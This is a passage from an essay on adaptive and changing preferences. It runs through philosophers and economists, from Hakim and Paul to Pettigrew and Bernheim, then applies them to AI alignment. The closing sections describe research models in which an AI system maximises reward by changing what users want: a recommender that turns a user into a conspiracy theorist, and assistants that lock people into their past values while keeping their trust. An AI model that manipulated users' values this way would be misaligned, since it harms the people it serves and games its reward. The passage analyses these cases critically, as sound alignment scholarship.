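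If Hakim is right, women's careers have grown since 1970 largely because the obstacles shrank, not because women's values changed. The work-centred women of 1950 had no good way to live as they wanted, and neither did many of the adaptive ones. This account fits the early writers well, since Wollstonecraft would have been an obvious example of a work-centred woman. It also fits how quickly women's applications to medical and law schools rose. Nearly all of the rise in women studying medicine after 1970 came from more women applying, not from schools accepting a larger share of the women who applied. One would expect this if women had already wanted medical careers and the obstacles had shrunk, but applications would have risen in the same way if women had only just begun to want those careers.

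Surveys like Hakim's can't separate these possibilities, because they measure preferences after women have had years to adjust to their circumstances. A woman who couldn't find affordable childcare at 28 may call herself home-centred at 40, and that may be an adaptive preference. Mill made the same point in 1869, when he wrote that women's supposed nature was artificial and owed a great deal to forced repression. Hakim replies that if constraints alone explained women's choices, women with the same income, education and children should choose much the same things, and they don't. She also argues in *Women, careers, and work-life preferences* that countries with generous family policies have a stronger glass ceiling, which she takes as a sign of lasting differences in what men and women want. But long periods of leave also make it more costly for employers to promote women, and that could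 produce a glass ceiling even if men and women wanted the same things.

*Work orientation and wives' employment careers* (2007) tested Hakim's theory on British women surveyed repeatedly between 1991 and 2001. Preferences mattered, since having young children reduced full-time work less among work-centred women than among others. Constraints mattered too, and the women who had worked continuously tended to be childless. Women with less traditional views worked more, and working made their views less traditional. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that wider choice only reveals fixed differences. Two sisters who both want a job and a family at 20 could end up in different groups at 40 because only one lived near a good nursery, and each might sincerely say she had chosen the life she always wanted.

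## Judging lives and policies when values will change

Suppose a government could make it much easier for married women to have careers, and expects the women who start careers to care more about work as a result. To judge whether this would be good for them, it has to know how much they value a career compared with life at home. Their answer will depend on whether it asks them before or after the policy.

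Helen is a hypothetical woman whose home life and career are each scored from 0 to 10. Without the policy, her home life is an 8 and her career a 2. With it, her home life is a 5 and her career a 7. At first she gives home life a weight of 0.7 and career 0.3, so her life without the policy scores 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2. After some years at work, she gives home life a weight of 0.3 and career 0.7.

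| | Home life | Career | Score by old weights | Score by new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the policy | 8 | 2 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| With the policy | 5 | 7 | 5.6 | 6.4 |

By the old weights, the policy makes Helen's life somewhat worse. By the new ones, it makes her life much better. At each time she prefers the life she has then. If w is the weight on home life, the policy changes her score by

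−3w + 5(1 − w) = 5 − 8w

which is positive if w is below 0.625. More facts about the two lives would not settle the matter, because Helen and her later self agree on all four scores for home life and career.

Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, notes that what a person considers good at one time may conflict radically with what they consider good at another. The usual advice to care equally about every part of one's life doesn't help much, since the person's values in one part may conflict with their values in another.

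### Choosing a life one does not yet understand

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people can't make some of their biggest choices by comparing how good each life would be for them. One of her examples is an offer to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted say they love being vampires but that no human can understand what it is like. You can't tell how much you would enjoy it, and accepting would change what you enjoy. Paul thinks having a first child is similar. She suggests that people can still choose such a life rationally if they choose it to find out what it is like and who they will become, which she calls revelation.

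One objection is that other people's experience is evidence. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) writes that he has struggled for over a decade with whether to adopt a child, and has watched some friends come to value time with a new child above time with their friends. Someone in his position might think they have an 80% chance of rating parenthood at 8 and a 20% chance of rating it at 3. The weighted average is 7, which they could compare with a 6 for staying childless. Paul replies that settling such a personal question by statistics about other people would be inauthentic. Many parents would probably agree with her, but it is hard to see why ignoring good evidence would be more authentic.

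Revelation also doesn't help Helen. Even if she knew exactly what both lives are like, perhaps because she had a career before she married, her old and new weights would still conflict. Paul has found a second difficulty that is separate from Helen's, though the two often occur together.

Agnes Callard's theory of aspiration gives a reason to side with the later self. In Minds Almost Meeting's *Aspiration*, Callard defines aspiration as the process of rationally acquiring a new intrinsic value. Getting yourself to enjoy exercise for the sake of your health is not aspiration, because you already value health. Neither is working towards a difficult goal whose value you already appreciate. An aspirant has only a glimpse of the value. Someone learning to love classical music tries to hear what is good in it, rather than just putting it on and waiting to see whether they like it. In her book *Aspiration*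 (2018), Callard describes a student who promises herself chocolate for staying awake through a symphony, knowing that this reason stands in for a better one she can't yet fully grasp. If Helen takes up her profession in this spirit, she can regard her new weights as a better understanding of what work is worth.

Robin Hanson objects that such people learn about their values without changing them. If he discovers that he likes mushrooms, he would also have liked them 12 years ago if anybody had served him some. Callard replies that it is trivially true that people had the potential to like whatever they come to like. She points out that someone who has just learned some geometry did not know it before.

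This is a good reply, but the comparison with geometry helps only if there is something to get right. People can work just as hard at learning to love something worthless. Callard mentions that someone may be so determined to see the value in a person or a field that they put a great deal into it and still fail. Her theory also applies only to changes that people work towards. If the policy shifts Helen's weights while she is busy with other things, she has not aspired to anything, and Callard's theory gives no reason to prefer the new weights.

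### Which of a person's attitudes count

A different approach is to let each possible self judge only the life she leads. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, considers someone who knows that if they marry, they will prefer being unmarried, and that if they stay unmarried, they will prefer being married. A year later, Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, set out such problems in a grid. Helen's looks like this:

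| | Life without the policy | Life with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| How she rates it if there is no policy | **6.2** | 5.6 |
| How she rates it if there is a policy | 3.8 | **6.4** |

Bykvist thinks only the diagonal matters, because how Helen would have felt about a life she never leads is irrelevant to how good that life is for her. So we compare 6.2 with 6.4, and the policy is slightly better for her.

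An alternative would be to average both selves' ratings of each life. Bykvist argues against this using the case of someone who would detest both lives if she led the first (−20 for each) and love both if she led the second (20 for each). Each life averages 0, yet the second is obviously better for her. In one of his versions of the marriage problem, a married person would rate marriage at −2 and single life at 0, while a single person would rate them at 8 and 6. On the diagonal, where each life is rated by the self who leads it, marriage gets −2 and single life gets 6. The person should therefore stay single, even though they will then wish they had married. Bykvist says we needn't subtract anything for that regret, because the 6 is how they feel about their whole life, regret included.

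His rule can give odd results. If the married person instead rated marriage 0 and single life −2, this person would prefer marriage whether or not they married, but the diagonal would still favour single life, by 6 to 0. Bykvist accepts this because the person would be glad of their life if single and largely indifferent to it if married.

The main objection is that the rule seems to favour any change that makes people easier to please. If a drug made Helen rate bare survival at 9, then under the rule, taking it would be the best thing that could happen to her. Bykvist excludes such cases by counting only attitudes that meet further conditions, for instance that the person formed them autonomously. That rules out the drug, but its implications are less clear for someone who has slowly learned to hope for little, like the widows Sen wrote about.

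The rule also requires us to compare how strongly two selves feel. Bykvist points out that people make such comparisons all the time, as when they say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath, but nobody can make them to within 0.2 on a ten-point scale. If Helen's ratings after the policy were 4% too high compared with her earlier ones, the 6.4 would equal about 6.1 on her earlier scale and the verdict would change, so in practice her two lives are tied on Bykvist's view.

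Pettigrew criticises approaches that judge each moment only by the values the person has at that moment. In his example, Aneri can become a conservation officer or a police officer. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more, and the job will suit her new values very slightly better than conservation would suit her present ones. It seems too strong to say that this advantage obliges her to join, no matter how much her values would have to change. Pettigrew asks what it would mean to value something if you would happily accept any radical change in your values that got you more of what you then wanted.

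Judging by the values a person would like to have doesn't solve the problem either, because people's views about which values to have can change along with the values themselves. It can still help someone like Pettigrew's Giang, who cares only about serious things but wishes he cared a little more about frivolous ones.

Pettigrew's own proposal is that a person should choose as if on behalf of a group made up of their past, present and future selves. It works in three steps:

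1. For each way things could turn out, work out what you would value at each time in your life.
2. Take a weighted average of how all these selves rate that outcome.
3. Multiply each average by how likely you now think the outcome is, given your choice, and add up the results.

Helen needs to average her selves' values but not their beliefs. All the selves want their beliefs to be true, so she can use her present beliefs, taking into account any evidence the other selves provide. But a later self would have a complaint if Helen ignored what that self cared about.

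Without the policy, Helen's weights never change, and all her selves rate her life at 6.2. With it, her earlier self rates it at 5.6 and her later self at 6.4. If the earlier self counts for a fraction a, the average is

5.6a + 6.4(1 − a) = 6.4 − 0.8a

which is above 6.2 only if a is below a quarter. For example, if every year from 18 to 80 counts equally, the policy is better for Helen only if her weights change before she is about 33.

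The obvious weakness is that the verdict now depends on a. Pettigrew says in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), a short summary of his view, that people owe their future selves some weight because their decisions affect those selves. They may also owe some weight to past selves who made sacrifices for them. He accepts that this allows many different weightings. It rules out ignoring Helen's later self, but it allows a to be 0.2 or 0.4, which give opposite verdicts.

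Another of his cases shows why it would be a mistake to give the later self all the weight. Deborah has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around 40, but if she waits three months, there is no such risk. She knows that if she conceives now, she will love that particular child and prefer having had them to having had any other. Few people would think her future gladness is a good enough reason to conceive now.

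Averaging also has a technical problem, which is that the answer can depend on how finely we describe the options. In Pettigrew's example, two friends, Maura and Noni, are thinking of seeing a film called *Washington*, which could be a biography of the president or a modern political drama. Maura would rate the biography at 3 and the drama at −5, and is 75% sure that it is the biography. Noni has the opposite tastes and is 75% sure that it is the drama. Each therefore rates going at 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1, and staying at home at 0. But their ratings of each possible film average −1. So they should go if we average their ratings of "seeing *Washington*", and stay at home if we average their ratings of each possible film. The same problem could arise with two selves of one person. Pettigrew thinks we should average the more detailed ratings, because they are the reasons for the less detailed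 ones. That seems right, although Matthias Hild has shown that in some cases the answer keeps switching as the descriptions become more detailed.

### A standard outside preference

Martha Nussbaum's answer avoids choosing between Helen's weights. In *Women and Human Development*, she lists ten central capabilities, which are things that people should be able to do or be:

- live a life of normal length
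- have good health
- move about freely and safely
- use their senses, imagination and thought
- form emotional attachments
- plan their own life
- live with others and have their respect
- live in relation to animals and nature
- play
- control their surroundings, which includes taking part in politics, owning property and seeking work on equal terms.

Nussbaum thinks that governments should bring everyone up to a threshold on every item, and that a surplus on one can't make up for a shortfall on another. The threshold applies to what people are able to do, not to what they choose to do. A person who fasts for religious reasons could eat well, while a starving person could not. If employers could refuse to hire Helen because she was married, Nussbaum would call for a change in the law, even if Helen was content at home.

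This is a good way to judge severe deprivation, and it lets Nussbaum object to conditions that people have learned to accept. It is much less useful for judging lives above the thresholds. If Helen could seek work on equal terms both before and after the policy, we can't tell from the list whether an 8 and a 2 are better than a 5 and a 7.

People also ask who is entitled to write such a list. Sen, who developed the capability approach before Nussbaum, declined to set a fixed list and preferred to leave its contents to public discussion. Nussbaum treats hers as open to revision and hopes people with very different views of life could accept it for political purposes. But the more the list's authority rests on their acceptance, the more it depends on values that may change.

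Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for its holder when judged from one point in time and good when judged from another. If a transformative experience leads someone to adapt, what she now prefers may have become better for her than what she would otherwise have wanted. For example, a woman of 70 may have built her life around her family because nobody would employ her at 20. Coming to prefer family life may have been bad for her, but a reformer's attempt to remove that preference now could also be bad for her. Nussbaum can accept this, because giving a woman the chance to work doesn't mean pushing her to take it.

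### Wants that economic life produces

In his 1922 article "Ethics and the Economic Interpretation", the economist Frank Knight objected to judging policies by how well they satisfy people's wants. He argued that wants are products of economic life as well as causes of it, and that people chiefly seek "more, and better wants" rather than the satisfaction of the wants they already have. If that is true, economists can't fully judge an economic system by how efficiently it satisfies wants that it helped to create. By that measure, a society that taught women like Helen to weight home life at 0.7 and then kept them at home would do well, but so would a society that taught them the opposite and sent them out to work.

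But calling some wants better than others requires an ethical standard, and Knight didn't believe any science could supply one, so he raised the problem without giving economists a method for solving it.

In *The Affluent Society* (1958), John Kenneth Galbraith argued that production in rich countries increasingly creates the wants it satisfies, through advertising and through people's desire to keep up with one another. He called this the dependence effect. He illustrated it with a man whom demons attack every morning, filling him with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware or orange squash. It would be reasonable to supply him with these things. But if he had bred the demons himself, and supplying him only stirred them up, it would make more sense to deal with the demons. Galbraith concluded that increasing private consumption was less urgent than economists supposed, and that rich countries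 should spend more on public services.

Friedrich Hayek replied in "The Non Sequitur of the 'Dependence Effect'" (1961) that people learn nearly all their wants, beyond food, shelter and sex, from those around them. Nobody would want to read a particular novel if no one had written it, but that doesn't make literature unimportant. He added that no single producer can decide what people will want, because many producers and other influences compete for their attention.

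Hayek is right that a want can matter even if production created it, but he doesn't show that satisfying such wants always makes people better off. Bykvist's distinction between preferring something to its alternative and feeling positive about it helps to separate the cases. Most people prefer not having a headache to having one, but they feel neutral about not having one. If somebody made you dread headaches and then prevented them, your life would be no better than before.

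Suppose, similarly, that an advertisement makes people ashamed of how they smell, which makes their lives 2 points worse, and that a deodorant then restores the 2 points. An economist who starts counting after the advertisement will credit the manufacturer with a gain of 2 points, although the advertisement and the deodorant together have left people no better off. By contrast, a reader who comes to love a novel has something she is positively glad of. Galbraith's argument holds for the deodorant and Hayek's for the novel. Neither of them settled the factual question of how much consumption resembles each case.

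Samuel Bowles reviewed evidence on such questions in "Endogenous Preferences" (1998). He argued that markets and other institutions shape preferences in several ways, including by framing situations, rewarding certain behaviour, and influencing what work people do and how parents raise their children. He drew on research by the sociologist Melvin Kohn, which found that people whose jobs call for independent judgement tend to value self-direction more, for themselves and for their children, than people in closely supervised jobs. Independent-minded people may also choose jobs that call for independent judgement, but when Kohn and Carmi Schooler followed American men over ten years, they found effects in both directions.

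If Bowles is right, an economist who assumes fixed preferences may misjudge both what a policy will do and whether it is good. A town might pay its volunteers, expecting more help, and end up with people who help only for pay. Some of his evidence, though, has a simpler explanation, which is that people act differently in different situations without changing what they value. The same person may bargain hard with a stranger at noon and be generous with friends in the evening. This may also explain the day-care fine. Kohn's findings are more convincing evidence that values change, because the men took what they had learned at work home to their children.

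### A model of chosen outlooks

Knight and Bowles say that economic life changes preferences, but they don't say how an economist could calculate the size of the change. Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021) offer a method in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*. In their theory, people adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. They judge the future partly by the worldview they have now and partly by the one they expect to have. The weight on the present worldview, λ, measures how inflexible they are.

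Helen's scores can illustrate the mechanism. Suppose she has a home outlook (weights of 0.7 and 0.3), could adopt a career outlook (0.3 and 0.7), and will live in whichever way suits the outlook she has. This time nobody imposes a policy on her, and both lives are open. If she keeps her outlook and stays at home, every year is worth 6.2. If she adopts the career outlook and takes a job, she now values each future year at

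5.6λ + 6.4(1 − λ)

This is above 6.2 only if λ is below a quarter. If λ is 0.1, she gets 6.32 and changes, but if λ is 0.5, she gets 6.0 and doesn't. The formula is the same as the one for Pettigrew's average, but Pettigrew uses it to work out what Helen should do, while Bernheim and colleagues use it to predict what she will do.

A person can also have a mixture of two outlooks. In their online appendix, Bernheim and colleagues prove that people in this kind of situation end up with one pure outlook or the other, depending on which side of a threshold they start. For Helen's scores, with λ at 0.5, the threshold is a mixture of 87.5% home and 12.5% career. Two sisters who start at 90% and 85% home would both rather stay at home at first, but the first will become wholly devoted to home and the second to her career.

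The theory also implies that temporary policies can have permanent effects. Suppose λ is 0.5, Helen is looking 30 years ahead, and she has to take a job for the first few years. (For simplicity, this ignores mixed outlooks and counts every year equally.) If she keeps her home outlook, she values each year in the job at 5.6 and each later year at home at 6.2. If she adopts the career outlook now, she values every year at 6.0.

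| Years she has to work | Total if she keeps the home outlook | Total if she adopts the career outlook | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 183 | 180 | Keeps it and goes home afterwards |
| 10 | 180 | 180 | Either |
| 15 | 177 | 180 | Adopts the career outlook and stays at work |

Helen would most like to adopt the career outlook while she has to work and then go back to her old one, but she can foresee that she won't want to go back. Once she has the career outlook, keeping it is worth 6.4 a year, while returning to the old one is worth only 0.5 × 3.8 + 0.5 × 6.2 = 5.0. So after 15 years of compulsory work, she keeps working even though she is free to stop, and by the restored-costs test her values have changed. Bernheim and colleagues prove more generally that, in situations like hers, any long enough ban on one option permanently changes people's worldview. A temporary tax or subsidy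 does the same if it is large enough to make them choose the other option whatever their worldview.

They also consider a restriction that could end in any year. People adapt to it in stages, returning to their old outlook if it ends early and keeping the new one if it ends late. This is a plausible account of how some adaptive preferences form, and it might explain why some disappear quickly when conditions improve and others don't.

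These conclusions follow from the theory's assumptions, but it is harder to say how far real people choose their outlooks. Someone may choose a church, a university or a circle of friends partly because of who they will become there. It is less natural to think of Helen choosing how much her children matter to her. Researchers would also have to measure λ before people decide, or they could explain any decision afterwards by saying how flexible the person must have been.

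### When it is safe to assume fixed preferences

If people are only responding to prices or new facts, the same weights apply before and after, and assuming fixed preferences does no harm. Even when weights change, the verdict on a policy may stay the same. Helen's case is difficult because her weight on home life falls below 0.625, the point at which the two lives are equally good. If it had fallen only from 0.7 to 0.65, the policy would have made her life worse by both sets of weights.

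This is probably the usual situation for policies that take effect within a few years, since the panel surveys found that adults' average ratings of broad values change slowly. The assumption is riskier for policies that work over decades or affect young people, whose values change more.

Some policies are good by either set of weights. Suppose that cheap childcare would lower Helen's home life only from 8 to 7 while raising her career from 2 to 7. Her life would then score 7 however she weighted the two parts, a gain of 0.8 by the old weights and 3.2 by the new ones. An economist who assumed fixed preferences would be right that childcare helps her, but might be wrong about whether it is worth the money. If the taxes to pay for it lowered her score by 2 points, she would lose 1.2 overall by the old weights and gain 1.2 by the new ones.

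When the two sets of weights give different rankings, one cautious response is to refuse to rank the options. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose that economists call one option better than another only if people never choose the other when the first is available. Helen would choose home life before the policy and a career after it, so by this rule neither is better. But the government still has to act, and it will probably leave things as they are.

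One reason to give more weight to Helen's later judgement is that she has by then tried both lives, which John Stuart Mill required of anyone who compares two pleasures. But this reason is weak if trying a career itself changed her weights, since she might have come to prefer any life she spent long enough in. How the change came about matters more. If she had good information and could have gone home at any time, her new weights deserve more trust than if her employer or the government had set out to instil them.

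An economist can't reasonably use whatever preferences people have at the time and treat them as fixed. One who did would advise against the policy before its introduction, because Helen's score would fall from 6.2 to 5.6. Ten years later, the same economist would advise against repealing it, because her score would fall from 6.4 to 3.8.

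## What changing values mean for AI alignment

Anyone deciding on a policy for someone like Helen has to choose between her earlier and later values. Engineers face a similar choice in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with people's values or intentions. If those values can change, and especially if AI systems can change them, it is unclear which values the systems should follow. The usual training methods settle this by default, because they record what people prefer at one time and treat those preferences as fixed.

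### Where alignment methods assume fixed values

The most common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a language model, perhaps a blunt one and a tactful one, and pick the better of each pair. Engineers then fit a reward model, which is a program that scores answers, so that its scores predict these picks. A standard formula puts the chance that someone picks answer A over answer B at

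1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where d is A's score minus B's. If 73% of people pick the tactful answer, d comes out at about 1. The engineers then train the language model to give high-scoring answers. Suppose tastes shift, and a few years later only 40% of people would pick the tactful answer. A reward model fitted to new judgements would put d at about −0.4, but the old one still puts it at 1, so the language model goes on being tactful.

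Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, note that the same is true of direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. A company can collect new judgements for its next model. That probably deals with shifts in taste, but it doesn't show which judgements to trust if the company's last model helped to change them.

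For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 much-cited papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024. They found that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values and 79% never explained what they meant by values. By their count, 53% treated values as static, but this figure is shaky because two readers of the same paper agreed on that question only 51% of the time, and the count includes papers that just didn't explain how values change.

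Comparisons also record what people choose, not what they value for its own sake. Suppose an assistant books music lessons for the person with ten free hours a week, and learns that its user wants 1.5 lessons. When a teacher moves in next door, the user wants 3, so the assistant is out of date even though the user's ends haven't changed. An assistant that had learned the weight on music, 0.3, could have worked out the new number. But choices alone often can't show whether the weight on something has changed or only how much time or money it takes, as Adams and colleagues proved for purchases. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites an even more awkward result by Armstrong and Mindermann. A person's behaviour fits both the theory that they are pursuing what they want and the theory that they want the opposite and systematically do what they least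 want. A preference for simpler theories does not rule out the second.

### Telling a changed view from an unreliable answer

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people the same moral questions several times. Each question described two kidney patients and asked which should get the only available kidney. The patients could differ in eight respects, including how many children depended on them, how many years of life a transplant would give them and how much they drank before diagnosis. Participants answered 60 questions per session, in up to five sessions spread over at most two weeks. Six of the questions appeared twice in every session. The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed the attention checks and finished at least three sessions.

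When asked the same question repeatedly, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the question. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. Even a 20% rate is compatible with settled views. Someone who never changes their mind but answers by mistake 20% of the time will give different answers on two occasions 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8).

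To look for changed views, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session, estimating how much each feature mattered to that person. They then scored how often the models from two sessions predicted the same choice, correcting for chance agreement. For example, if two models agree on 85% of cases and chance would give 50%, the score is (0.85 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.7. If a person's answers vary but their model stays much the same, they probably have a stable view and apply it unreliably. If the model shifts, their view may have changed.

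By this test, 55 people had varying answers but a steady model, while 202 had a shifting model. The researchers split the sample at the median, so about half had to count as shifting. Among people with steady answers, the models became simpler over time, as if people were relying increasingly on the features they thought most important. They may have worked out what they believed, or been tired. Among the 153 whose answers and models both varied, the weights changed erratically between sessions, which looks more like noise.

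This is a sensible approach, but the two measures are not independent. If someone makes mistakes on a fifth of 60 questions, the models fitted to two sessions will differ even if the person's view has not changed. People with less steady answers tended to have less steady models (the correlation was 0.65), so much of the shifting could be noise. Agreement between models also fell as the gap between sessions grew, which constant noise would not produce, but the correlation was only −0.12.

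Whatever the cause, unsteady people were harder to predict. One kind of model, trained separately on each person's answers, made errors 16 percentage points more often for people unsteady in both respects than for people steady in both. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers have to ask people for their reasons, because choices cannot show why someone changed. Two weeks is too short to tell us much about intrinsic values. The study is better evidence that measuring someone's moral views once gives only a rough result, as it did in the panel surveys.

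### Systems that gain by changing people

Engineers could keep the target current by rewarding a system for satisfying people as they are at each moment. But then the system can do better by changing what satisfies them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this with a mathematical model in which a person's reward function can change in response to what the system does. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy videos or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want the videos, so the first one scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he rates each video at 100. If leaving him alone is worth 0, the totals are:

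| Number of steps | Show a video at every step | Leave Bob alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 |
| 10 | 800 | 0 |

A system that plans three or more steps ahead will therefore convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning to maximise clicks have much the same objective, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. This objective resembles Bykvist's rule that only the self who leads a life should judge it, and both have the weakness of favouring whatever makes people easier to please.

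Judging everything by Bob's original values avoids this, unless he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he values. In the example, he would recover if the system left him alone. But by his initial values, every video is worth 100, so the system keeps showing them and he never recovers. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Similarly, a therapy chatbot trained on what a patient endorses at first might encourage unhealthy thought patterns that he would otherwise have come to question.

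They compare eight possible objectives and find faults in all of them. Some reward the system for influencing people in ways they would not want, and others are so cautious that the best action is often to do nothing. Planning fewer steps ahead protects Bob but can create other incentives to influence people. We also can't tell from the numbers alone whether influence is bad. Suppose that instead of conspiracy videos, the system plays Bob string quartets that bore him until he learns to hear what is good in them. The table would be the same, but many people would be glad that somebody had played them the quartets.

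The model would be more useful if it distinguished changes in beliefs from changes in preferences. It groups both, along with emotions, into a person's "cognitive state". Bob has mainly acquired false beliefs, and a system could refuse to deceive him without deciding which of his values should count. (AI can also correct such beliefs. Tomašev and colleagues cite Costello and colleagues' finding that short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months.) But a ban on deception would not settle what to do about the quartets, or about anything else that changes what people care about without deceiving them.

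### Value lock-in

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill discusses the larger danger that a society's values could become fixed for a very long time, perhaps because powerful AI systems uphold them. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind examine a less dramatic way this could happen, through AI personal assistants that know their users well.

In their model, a person's values are a point in a space, and so are the values that would suit present conditions best. The second point moves as technology and society change. At each step the person moves a little at random, and also

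- towards the values that suit present conditions, at a rate w
- towards their friends' values
- towards the assistant's picture of their values, at a rate α.

The assistant updates its picture at a rate λ. This picture is an average of the person's past values in which recent ones count most, so the assistant always pulls people back towards what they used to value. If conditions change at a constant speed v, and we ignore friends and chance, the person ends up behind by

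(v/w) × (1 + α/λ)

The default settings in the simulations include v = 0.002 and w = 0.05, which give these distances:

| Assistant's pull (α) | Speed of its updates (λ) | How far the person lags | How far the assistant's picture lags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.084 |

The person has little chance of noticing, because in the first three rows the assistant's picture of them is always 0.02 away from the person, however far both have fallen behind. People in the model use the assistant less only if its picture of them seems wrong, so with the default settings they keep using it more than 99% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

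They also simulated sudden changes. After an extreme one, people with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, while people with α = 0.5 stayed far from the values that would have suited them. The damage is greater if institutions follow what people value, because conditions then change more slowly. If institutions respond as fast as people learn, and α equals λ, society changes at a third of the speed at which outside forces push it. Without the assistant's pull, it would change at half the speed of those forces.

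Tomašev and colleagues suggest that when a person has fallen behind, assistants should weaken their pull on that person and update their picture of them faster. Weakening the pull alone is not enough, because the assistant keeps its old picture and later draws the person back towards it.

The model contains no data from real users, and its main result follows almost directly from the assumption that assistants pull people towards their past values. The experiments that Tomašev and colleagues cite show that AI can persuade people of something new, which is a different effect. They also treat the values that suit present conditions as the right ones. In a country sliding into dictatorship, an assistant that held people to their old values might protect them, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't distinguish such cases. Their remedy has a related problem, since the assistant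 would need to know how far a person is from the right values. (The simulated people also never die or have children, so the model leaves out cohort replacement.)

The result still shows a real defect in learning only from the past. In terms of Pettigrew's weighing of selves, an assistant that learns this way gives future selves no weight. In another 2026 paper, which Tomašev and colleagues build on, Kanwal and Tran propose managing how a person's preferences change over time. Whoever does this has to decide which changes to allow.

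### Ammann on legitimate value change

Ammann takes up this question in *The Value Change Problem*, the essay series that includes her defence of malleable values. She argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate value changes nor prevent legitimate ones. Whether a change is legitimate depends on how it came about, not on whether the new values are better, since a person may judge that differently by the old values than by the new ones.

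Three of Ammann's characters come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects that he is missing something, and spends weeks listening closely until he enjoys jazz as much as his friend does. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley had no opinion about jazz until a recommender system supplied one video after another. Ammann considers Daniel's change legitimate and Elsa's illegitimate. She judges by how far the person directed the process and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Finley's case falls in between. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but Finley didn't set out to appreciate jazz, and recommender systems can encourage compulsive viewing for profit.

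The criteria work well for adults who decide to explore something, but many ordinary changes would fail them. A girl whose parents instilled less shame in her did not direct the process, and neither did the pupils in Haryana who became more favourable to equality after two years of classes. Becoming a parent also changes people, and nobody can stop halfway. One of Ammann's readers compares such changes to crossing a hanging bridge, where stopping midway would be dangerous. Ammann accepts that her criteria will sometimes rule out good changes, but thinks that giving them up would risk much worse. She presents them as a starting point and suggests testing them on parenting and education.

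The other half of her claim is about value changes that never happen. Suppose George asks an assistant to suggest a new hobby. If it considers only what he already likes, he may never find one he would have learned to love. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse, in which people express a value as a number, such as a grade or a step count, and stop noticing whatever the number leaves out. For example, a firm that uses software to screen job applicants by fixed criteria will reject some unusual people it would have liked, and so lose the chance to learn from them that its criteria were wrong.

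Freezing George's tastes interferes with his life, but so does steering him towards new ones. The assistant has to suggest something, and whatever it suggests becomes easier for him to try. If people tend to adopt ends that are easy to try, as Schmidtz's account implies, the assistant can influence what George values for its own sake without persuading him of anything. Other AI programs can also do this. One that composes music for free but can't help with pottery makes music easier to take up relative to pottery, whatever its designers intended. An assistant could leave more of the decision to George by offering several very different hobbies and explaining why it chose them, but its choice of hobbies would still influence him.

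### Aiming at something that changes less

One alternative, which another of Ammann's readers supports, is to align AI with values deep enough to stay the same. In this version of the case for fixed ends, people's real intrinsic values are the ones they don't want to lose. If people want their society's arrangements to develop, for instance, their lasting value is a view about how those arrangements should develop, and an AI could aim at that. The reader accepts that actual people are confused about their deepest values and drift away from them, and concludes that we should work out what those values are.

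Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes that a very powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, as far as those wishes agree. In its simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box B corrects for his false belief and serves the end he already had. Acting on the wishes of an improved Fred with different ends is harder to justify, especially if the present Fred would not understand those ends even after a long explanation.

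Yudkowsky's proposal lets values change, but it works only if the changes lead to a definite result. Ines could have become a surgeon or a nurse and had coherent ends either way, so what she would want after more reflection may depend on which facts she learned first. Ammann also doubts that each person has a single extrapolated self. And nobody knows how to compute what Ines would want, let alone what everyone would, so the proposal still describes only a goal.

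Biology gives some reason to expect a stable core of values. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, traces basic values to the needs of organisms that have to keep themselves alive. People will probably not stop minding pain, hunger or cold because machines become cheaper, and adults' ratings of broad values also change slowly. An AI that aimed to avoid hurting or starving people would therefore have a fairly stable goal. But an assistant can make few of its decisions from these values alone. For example, it couldn't work out from them whether Helen should take a job. Heylighen thinks nobody could write down a complete function for human values, because too many considerations interact. And if Ngo is right that strategies turn into goals, there may be no separate set of deep values to find.

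Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an AI should meet the standards that go with its role, as agreed by the people with a stake in it, rather than aim at preferences. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values as situations arise, and that preferences vary too much with time and context to guide a system that does many kinds of work. Under the standards for an assistant, a good one would not turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even if he would be pleased afterwards.

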